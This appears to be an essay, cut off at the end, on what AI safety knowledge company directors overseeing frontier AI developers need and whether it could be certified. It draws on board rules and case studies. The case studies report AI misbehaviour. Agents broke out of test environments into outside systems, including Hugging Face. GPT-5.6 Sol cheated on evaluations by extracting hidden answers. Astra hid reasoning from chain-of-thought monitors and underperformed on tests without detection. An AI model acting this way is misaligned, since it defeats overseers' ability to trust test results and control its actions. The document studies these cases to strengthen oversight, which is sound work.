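# Defining and certifying AI safety competence for company directors

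## What frontier AI boards do and what a certificate is

A company director's AI safety competence is the knowledge and judgment needed to oversee the severe risks of the company's AI models. It became a practical matter on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

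The Accord is about a page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main promises. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their makers intend) during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive all their reports and make sure the problems they find get fixed.

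The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Legislators are also acting. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions compulsory safety audits in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress with provisions on corporate governance.

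On 3 December 2026 the White House set deadlines for the promises. CNA reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the Accord. (The December list of companies names SpaceX in place of xAI, which signed in September.) An auditor who starts on 31 December will have only a month to work before 31 January, so some of the first committee meetings will probably deal with plans more than findings.

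Neither the wording that Republic World quotes nor the December milestones specify what committee members must know. The only condition on members is independence from the company, which has no bearing on whether they can follow a report about a model's behaviour. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and set standards, so a knowledge requirement may still come. For now the Accord leaves even the basics of auditing open, with no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. California has gone further with auditors, and Crowell & Moring mention new state laws that create a process for validating them. People who audit AI companies may therefore have to demonstrate their skill, but the directors who read the audits need only satisfy whoever appointed them.

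### Directors and managers

A company's managers decide what to build, hire the staff, train the models and sell the product. The board of directors oversees them and usually has a dozen members or fewer, most of them part-time. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and checks that managers' reports are true and that the company follows the law and its own rules. Committees of a few directors each do much of the detailed work. A director is "independent" if they do not work for the company and have no other substantial tie to it. OpenAI's safety committee was not independent in August 2024, because its members included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024).

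Anyone writing an exam for directors needs to know how boards and managers divide the work. At a frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached), managers normally decide whether to release a new model. The board's role is to ask whether the evidence supports that decision and to step in if it does not. Directors do not test models or write safeguards themselves. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at OpenAI the chief executive decides on releases and a board committee can halt them. It is less clear whether Anthropic's managers must defer to its board on such decisions. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit mandate requiring them to.

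A board can also have the formal power to make a decision but be unable to make it last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how well the directors understood AI, but better evidence that directors can use their formal power and still lose within a week, which no test of technical knowledge would detect.

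Deloitte's *Board use of AI* asked respondents from company boards in general what they had done in the past six months to improve their AI competence. Of 69 responses, 77% named briefings or education sessions from management, 26% named presentations by outside experts, and only 14% had considered AI expertise when recruiting directors. Briefings from managers are inexpensive and well informed, but they come from the people whose work the board is supposed to check, so a director who has learned everything from managers will find it hard to notice what they left out.

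### The risks, and the documents that describe them

AI safety, for a director's purposes, covers four kinds of trouble.

The most obvious risk is misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or working out how to make a chemical weapon. The Accord's clause on internal controls lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

Loss of control means a model acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Mild forms have already occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from environments meant for testing and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Mascellino adds that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

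A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files that a thief can copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. None of the Accord's four promises covers theft, so a committee that took the Accord as its whole agenda would leave out the risk that can undo its work on the other risks.

Failures in deployment are mistakes that happen in ordinary use, without malicious intent or loss of control over the model. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise patient notes, and the model gets a dose wrong without anyone noticing.

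Directors learn about these risks mostly from written material. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, one test might check whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, another whether it tends to report that it failed to finish a task, and a third whether a hostile user can get it to do something it first refused. A good result on one kind of test doesn't imply a good result on the others, and a summary slide that reads "passed safety evaluations" may not show which kinds the staff ran.

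In a system card, a developer reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A system card can list findings without drawing a conclusion from them, but a safety case must reach a conclusion and give evidence for each step towards it. For example, it might argue that a model cannot do a particular harmful task, or that a safeguard will stop it if it can. A director reading a safety case should be able to find the step that, if wrong, would invalidate the conclusion, and ask how well the company has tested it.

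### Whom the companies have chosen

Without a stated requirement, the best guide to what the companies think a safety overseer should know is who they have appointed. Five recent appointees come from a wide range of backgrounds.

| Person | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Director, OpenAI Foundation; chairs its Safety and Security Committee | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon; research on the robustness of models |
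| Paul Christiano | Director, OpenAI Foundation; member of the same committee | Alignment researcher; evaluated frontier models for the US government |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director, Anthropic | Physician-scientist; chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | National security; chief executive of the Center for a New American Security |
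| Ben Bernanke | Trustee, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Economist; chair of the Federal Reserve, 2006–2014 |

Kolter and Christiano differ in their positions as well as their careers. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano also sits on that board and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, although Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he was joining both boards as a director.

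Fontaine and Bernanke are trustees at Anthropic, not directors. They belong to a separate body whose main power is to appoint four of the company's seven directors. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. They hold no shares in the company, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." It also depends on the trustees' ability to recognise competence in others, since a trustee who cannot tell a competent safety overseer from one who only seems competent will appoint either about as often. A certificate might therefore be more useful to trustees than to directors.

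Kolter and Christiano probably know enough about evaluations to write an exam on them. The case for Narasimhan rests on experience in another field. Anthropic stresses that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, which is relevant if the habit of demanding evidence before release carries over from drugs to models. It may well carry over, but nobody has shown that it does, and drug companies have agreed trial methods to rely on. Anthropic likewise points to Bernanke's handling of the 2008 financial crisis and Fontaine's years in government.

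Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which sets out the original design, describes five trustees and lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise. When Bernanke joined as the fourth trustee in July 2026, the company summarized the group's experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, without mentioning AI safety. Some of the trustees may know a great deal about AI safety, but outsiders cannot tell, which is roughly the gap a qualification would fill.

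*AI Governance* (2026) quotes a memo in which lawyers at Debevoise argue that few people combine deep AI expertise with what it takes to serve as a director of a public company. A board would therefore not quickly fill a seat that required both. It can instead spread the knowledge across several members, and a qualification could then show which part each of them knows.

### Certificate, certification, licence

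People use these words loosely, and anyone selling a course has a reason to keep it that way. Driving offers an example of each.

A certificate of completion proves that a person took a course, which may or may not have included a short test. For example, a British driver caught slightly over the speed limit may be offered a speed awareness course. A certificate from that course would be evidence that the driver attended, but not that they drive more safely afterwards.

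Certification is a statement by an independent body that a person has met a standard, and it usually has to be renewed. In the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents' advanced driving test, for example, an examiner who did not teach the candidate grades their driving, and the candidate retakes the test every three years. Independence is important because a school that examines its own pupils has a motive to pass them. The standard is important too, and AI safety has no agreed body of knowledge from which to write one.

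A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do a job. Even a skilled driver may not drive alone on a public road without one. Directors do not need a licence. Delaware's corporation statute, which governs many American companies, requires a director to be a natural person and leaves further qualifications to the company's charter or bylaws. A developer that wanted certified directors could already add that requirement to either document.

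An industry body might eventually run the exams. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers and runs the exams they have to pass. A similar body for AI could test people as well as set rules for companies, though this is only a possibility so far.

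### What a score is worth

Suppose somebody does build an exam. Two properties decide whether the result means anything.

Validity is how far a test score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Full marks on a written driving test are good evidence that a person knows the road signs, but weak evidence that they will brake in time on a wet road. An exam for directors would likewise need separate evidence that a person who passes can follow an evaluation report and that they will stand up to a chief executive who wants to release a model.

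Reliability is how consistent a person's score would be across different questions, cases or assessors. If two examiners watch the same driving test and one passes the driver while the other fails them, the result depends on the examiner.

Predictive validity is the correlation between test scores and later performance. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect linear relation in which performance rises with the score. The share of variation in performance that the score accounts for is a poor guide to how much a test helps an appointing body. That share is the square of the correlation, so it is only 4% for a correlation of 0.2 and 16% for 0.4.

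If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, choosing the higher scorer of two random candidates picks the better director half the time when the test is useless. It does so about 56 times in 100 when scores and performance have a correlation of 0.2, and about 63 times at 0.4. The candidates one most wants to keep out are the worst-performing fifth. If the top-scoring half of candidates pass, that fifth will make up 20 in every 100 who pass a useless test, about 16 at a correlation of 0.2, and about 11 at 0.4. That reduction is worth having when a bad appointment could do great harm, but at 0.4 the test would still certify some of the worst performers.

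Poor reliability drags these figures down further. In the standard model of test scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the performance measure).

Unreliable ratings of directors' performance can make an exam look less predictive than it is. If real competence correlates 0.5 with real performance, a perfect exam and perfect ratings would show a correlation of 0.5. With an exam reliability of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 for the ratings of directors' later work, the observed correlation would be about 0.32.

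The harder problem is the small number of directors. To have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.2 from zero at the usual 5% significance threshold, a researcher needs scores and performance records for nearly 200 people. A correlation of 0.4 requires just under 50. If each of the six signatories puts five directors on its committee, there will be thirty directors to study. The performance that matters most is what a director does when a severe accident is close, and that situation may never arise for any of them.

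## Listing what the director must be able to judge

Whoever writes an exam for directors has to decide what goes into it. The usual method is a job analysis, a systematic list of the tasks in a role and the knowledge and skill each one needs. Examiners of nurses and pilots use versions of it, and the work has four steps:

1. Collect the decisions the role contains, from the people who do the job and from the rules that give them their powers.
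2. Break each decision into tasks small enough for an examiner to watch. "Decide whether to halt a release" is too big. "Find the test result that the case for release depends on most" is about right.
3. Rate each task for how often it comes up and how much harm follows if someone does it badly.
4. Derive the knowledge each task needs, and drop any topic that no task needs.

The last step can shorten a syllabus a lot. It is hard to name a board decision that depends on knowing how a neural network learns, but a course on AI for directors may well spend an hour on the subject because textbooks start there.

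The rating step can give too little weight to rare but serious decisions. Raters often score frequency and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose reading a system card scores 4 for frequency and 3 for consequence, for a product of 12, while overruling the chief executive on a release scores 1 and 5, for a product of 5. An exam weighted by those products would give system cards more than twice as much space as the most serious decision a safety committee can make. Airlines train pilots for engine failure even though few will ever have one with passengers aboard. An exam for directors should likewise include any task with the top score for consequence, however rare.

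An analyst listing what nurses must be able to do can survey thousands of them, but the safety committees of frontier AI developers have perhaps a few dozen members between them, many of them new, so much of the list has to come from documents. A good place to start is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It compares the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve cover safeguards on deployed models, oversight of the policy itself, and how to update it. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Nine include conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight include conditions for stopping development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability during testing, so a director at one of the other five companies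 should not assume that a low test score is the best the model can do.

Managers do most of this work. Directors check it, and their tasks are easier to see at a company where a committee's powers are set out in writing.

### The powers of OpenAI's committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These conditions allow its Safety and Security Committee to require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit release. A contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives all the safety information its board receives.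 Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, called this a "pretty active role" in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The chief executive's powers come from a different document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles risks of severe harm. The chief executive or a designee makes every final deployment decision and accepts whatever risk remains after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The committee may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision.

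Neither document states whether a release must wait for the committee's vote. If it doesn't have to, the release goes ahead unless a member spots a problem in time, in papers that managers wrote. A director would then need to be able to tell which report is missing to make much use of the right to demand one.

On safety and security, the memorandum also allows committee members and the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, called this restriction the most important concession the attorneys general obtained. In an exam, a candidate would therefore lose marks for arguing that a delay would hurt revenue, but might not for arguing that it would keep a useful medical tool from patients.

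Directors may find it harder to obey the rule than to know it. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Delaware's attorney general asked that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The memorandum requires annual training for people who sit on both boards, but the training covers only their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care, and not how to read an evaluation.

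Some decisions concern the rules themselves. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A manager could truthfully report that a model poses no risk of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework even though the model might contribute to an accident that kills 500 people.

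OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. A director asked to accept such a change would have to judge a claim about a competitor's model from outside that company, probably while the competitor was taking customers.

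Even when the rules don't change, someone has to check that the company follows them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and in doing so violated SB 53, a California law. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release, Fortune (2026) reported. This is only an allegation, but a director could have raised the ambiguity beforehand by comparing the release plan with the framework line by line, which takes patience more than technical skill.

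### A breach during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during a test, so a committee that met only to consider releases would have had no reason to discuss the arrangements that failed.

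OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of those arrangements. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools. It later replayed the recorded activity with expanded monitoring, which raised an alert at a point more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easy test for a monitor, because its designers already know what happened. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards it then had on its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but was not using them where the agents were running.

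A director could have found that gap by asking which systems ran without the safeguards and what those systems could access. A director needs no engineering knowledge to ask this, but would only think to ask if they knew that a model can do damage before its release.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Directors who oversee such a pause need to know what evidence would justify ending it, and preferably to settle that before the delay starts costing the company money.

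### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

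OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising to revise it. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The release followed two days later, with the most advanced cyber capabilities restricted at first to a small group of testers. (OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.)

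A director who knew the framework would have asked in August whether anyone had written down the Critical standard, who had approved it, and what work on Astra was continuing in the meantime. *Path to Astra* answers some of these questions by describing stricter isolation for training, wider monitoring, and smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The committee should decide in writing whether those measures amount to a specified standard, because the framework makes further development depend on the answer.

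A director must also be able to interpret test results. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. A director should ask how many of those are stopped by OpenAI's other safeguards, which include software that screens for dangerous requests.

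Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is stronger evidence the more tests were run. If a model attempts no attacks in *n* independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. At a rate of 0.3%, a company that runs a million such tasks would see about 3,000 attempted attacks.

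OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, contained the result that most needed a director's attention. OpenAI monitors Astra partly through its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI reported that Astra can control this text better than Sol could and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

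OpenAI pointed out that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was following instructions to evade. It found no evidence of hidden codes in the chain of thought, and Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall. These are fair points, but OpenAI was extending its monitoring to customers' use of Astra just as one of the things it monitors became less informative. If a model can deliberately do badly without being detected, low scores on tests of dangerous ability are also weaker evidence. A director who approved the safeguards one at a time could easily miss both problems.

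### One test with three results

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can be missing from a single number. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR runs the model on software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve of roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

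Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

Sol made the calculation difficult because it often cheated. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same test software. METR (2026) therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

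| What METR did with cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

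Now suppose a director receives a slide that reads "METR time horizon: 11.3 hours" and nothing else.

The director should first find out what the hours measure. They refer to how long a task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that they are not how long the model can run without stopping. The model would fail half of all 11-hour tasks, so the figure does not mean it can be trusted with one. If β were 1, it would succeed four times in five only on tasks that take a person less than three hours.

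The director should next ask for the range. An interval of 5 to 40 hours runs from most of a working day to a full working week. If the two ends would lead to different decisions, the slide doesn't contain enough information to decide. If the figure on the slide were 71 hours, the upper end of its range would be more than five years of full-time work.

The most useful question a director can ask is what judgement calls the testers made and what the result would have been had they decided otherwise. The director can ask this without already knowing about the cheating. An honest answer would reveal that another scoring rule multiplies the result by about 24, from 11.3 hours to 270. At 11.3 hours, Sol looks roughly level with a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The higher figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time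 human work, so a slide based on the same test could either reassure or alarm the board.

A director should also ask what conclusion the time horizon is meant to support. METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR relied little on the time horizon for this conclusion. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so a director who wanted to check the conclusion would have to look at those scores.

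A director must also be able to judge who could have changed the report. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A committee member is better placed than the public to judge this, because the committee can require OpenAI's leadership to hand over what METR could not publish.

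Finally, for a director worried about loss of control, the cheating is probably more important than the horizon. METR was partly reassured because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had itself caught and shared incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

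About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Either better behaviour or better concealment could explain the difference. To distinguish between them, testers can have a model misbehave on purpose and count how often the monitors catch it. OpenAI ran tests like this, instructing Astra to evade the monitors, and it sometimes succeeded.

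### Eight competences

The list also needs to include the theft of a model's weights during training, although this risk was not central to any of these cases. OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development as well as at release.

Grouping the tasks by the knowledge they need gives eight competences.

| Competence | Decision it serves | A task for the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Using the committee's powers | Whether to halt a release or attach conditions to it | Sort a list of reasons for delay into those the mission rule allows and those it forbids |
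| Interpreting an evaluation | Whether to accept that a model is below a risk threshold | Find the scoring choice that could reverse the result |
| Testing a safety argument | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release | Find two safeguards that would fail for the same reason |
| Overseeing internal training and testing | Whether to pause a training run, and when to resume it | Ask which runs lack monitoring and what they can reach |
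| Judging the security of weights | Whether training may continue at the present level of protection | Work out who could copy the weights and how the company would find out |
| Holding the company to its framework | Whether to accept an exception or a change to the rules | Compare a release plan with the written commitments |
| Assessing an incident report | Whether management's remedy deals with the cause | Separate what the records show from what managers infer |
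| Choosing and challenging experts | Whose advice to rely on, and when to get a second opinion | Spot advice that goes beyond the adviser's field |

Most of this list comes from OpenAI's documents and the events of one summer, so an analyst should check it with people who have sat on such committees elsewhere. At a company whose board has no written power to stop a release, using the committee's powers would be a different and possibly harder competence.

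### How much directors can leave to experts

There is a serious argument that directors should leave most of what the table lists to other people. *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, makes this argument for company boards in general. It cites section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, under which a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and outside experts. A board can therefore hire people with the knowledge it lacks, as it hires accountants. The paper also warns that a designated AI expert on the board may do harm, because the other directors may defer to that person, stop asking questions and lose the incentive to learn. People with deep AI expertise also often have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies.

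Much of this is right. Someone who tests models full time will know more about evaluations than any part-time director, and a director's technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. But the lawyers also write that very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert on the board, and a frontier AI developer is surely one of those few.

The legal protection also has conditions. As the lawyers summarise them, the company must have selected the experts with reasonable care, and the director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the experts' competence. Meeting either condition takes some knowledge of the subject. A network security specialist may be able to judge whether a thief could steal the weights but not whether a model is hiding its reasoning. A director who thinks of both as "AI security" will not see where the adviser's expertise ends. Section 141(e) protects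 the director from liability but does nothing for people outside the company if the advice was wrong.

Getting independent advice is also difficult. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and the group decides whether to seek an outside opinion on the evidence it receives. Directors may not even know which experts the company still has. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A director who relies on such a team has to find out who is in it and whom they report to.

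Gesser and colleagues themselves say every director should have baseline AI literacy, so the disagreement is about how much more a safety committee needs. A workable standard is whether the candidate can find the flaw that would change the decision, with an expert present to answer questions. A director who would have accepted "11.3 hours" without question would not meet this standard, though meeting it doesn't require being able to calculate a time horizon.

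The standard will be harder to meet in some rows of the table than in others. A director can rely fairly heavily on outsiders for information security, where auditors work to established standards such as ISO 27001. Directors can rely less on outsiders to interpret evaluations and test safety arguments, since even METR could not settle how to score its own test. A committee probably needs at least two members who are strong in those areas, so that they can catch each other's mistakes.

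## Deciding whether the field is ready for a credential

An exam needs an answer key that competent people accept. Many alignment researchers doubt that their field could supply one, and call the field "preparadigmatic". The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for the achievements that researchers in a field share and take as models for new work. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools argue from their own foundations and disagree about which facts matter and what counts as a good result. In the study of light before Newton, one of Kuhn's examples, an exam would mostly have shown which school had taught the candidate.

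Alignment researchers give several reasons for calling their field pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition of the term, gives the usual one, which is that they broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Nobody can yet run an experiment to settle which lines of work could succeed with much more capable systems, and *Disagreements about alignment* adds that researchers may not agree on this because alignment research does not follow the standard scientific method.

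They also use the field's main word in different ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that technical-sounding definitions of "alignment" hide disagreements about values, and that researchers should make this clear to policymakers and other non-specialists. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further, claiming that alignment is not well defined and that any version concrete enough to define cannot be solved. If an exam asked "Is this model aligned?", Großmann and a researcher trying to solve alignment could not use the same marking scheme.

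The label fits some of what directors need to know much better than the rest. Security practice is the most settled part. Whether a particular employee could copy a file of weights doesn't depend on any theory of alignment. Incident reporting is similar up to a point, because two investigators who disagree about whether models have goals can still read the same logs and agree on when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, though they may disagree about why they did.

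Evaluation is less settled. METR publishes its formula and confidence intervals, so other testers can follow its method, but it could not get a robust result for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) says that researchers have neglected theoretical work on how to set evaluation standards. Better tests alone won't be enough. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that good behaviour in isolated settings is not sufficient, and that researchers need to understand AI well enough to anticipate misaligned objectives. Readiness differs between topics, so an examiner should assess each one separately rather than "AI safety" as a whole.

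### Where experience produces skill

People can become skilled at a task before anyone has a good theory of it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein conclude that this requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Klein had spent his career admiring experts' intuition and Kahneman had spent his documenting its failures, but they found that they mostly agreed.

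Nurses in intensive care units for newborns had both reliable cues and years of practice. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers also get years of practice, but public information offers them almost no reliable cues to learn from. People can't judge whether their own intuition reflects skill by how certain it feels, because unskilled intuition can feel the same.

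*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had already compared occupations in this way. Experienced livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts did well, while stockbrokers, court judges, intelligence analysts and personnel selectors did badly. Auditors were on both lists. They may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is normal in most professions.

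Neither paper covers company directors, so the ratings below are inferences from what each of the eight competences involves.

| Competence | Regular enough to learn? | Prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the company to its framework | Yes; the documents stay the same while the director compares them | Yes, from a worked answer |
| Using the committee's powers | Yes for reading the rules, no for overruling a chief executive | Only on the reading |
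| Judging the security of weights | Mostly; methods of attack change, but common weaknesses recur | Yes if the company hires people to attempt a theft; a real one may go unnoticed |
| Assessing an incident report | Partly; the record is fixed, but incidents differ | Sometimes, when a fuller investigation follows |
| Overseeing internal training and testing | Partly; gaps in monitoring are easy to describe | Only after a drill or an accident |
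| Interpreting an evaluation | Partly; scoring problems recur, but new models behave in new ways | Slow |
| Testing a safety argument | Poorly | Almost none |
| Choosing and challenging experts | Poorly | Slow and ambiguous |

A director learns very little about whether a safety argument was sound from a release that goes well. Suppose a director approves ten releases, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident. There is about an 82% chance that all ten will go well, in which case the director will probably become more confident. A director who halts a release learns even less, since nobody finds out what would have happened.

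However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, meaning judgments made without deliberate reasoning. A director usually has days to read a safety case and can work through it step by step. An exam on safety arguments should therefore give marks for written reasoning and none for a confident verdict. Examiners can also create the missing feedback by giving candidates old evaluation reports whose flaws are now known, or safety cases with faults planted in them. With planted faults, though, candidates learn to find only the kinds that examiners think of.

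Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, which a committee could use before any release. The members imagine that the plan has ended in disaster, spend two minutes writing down why, and read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. The exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that people tend to suppress once an organisation has committed to a plan.

### Choosing between experts

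A director who can't judge a safety argument alone will have to decide which experts to trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments they exchange, the number of other experts on each side, third-party assessments (including credentials), the two experts' interests, and their track records.

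A layperson usually can't check technical premises but can notice when one of two experts replies to every objection and the other replies to none. This sign is useful but fallible, since a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are.

Numbers are also less helpful than they look. Suppose advisers A and B both endorse the claim *H*, that a safeguard works. Goldman's analysis, rewritten in terms of odds, gives

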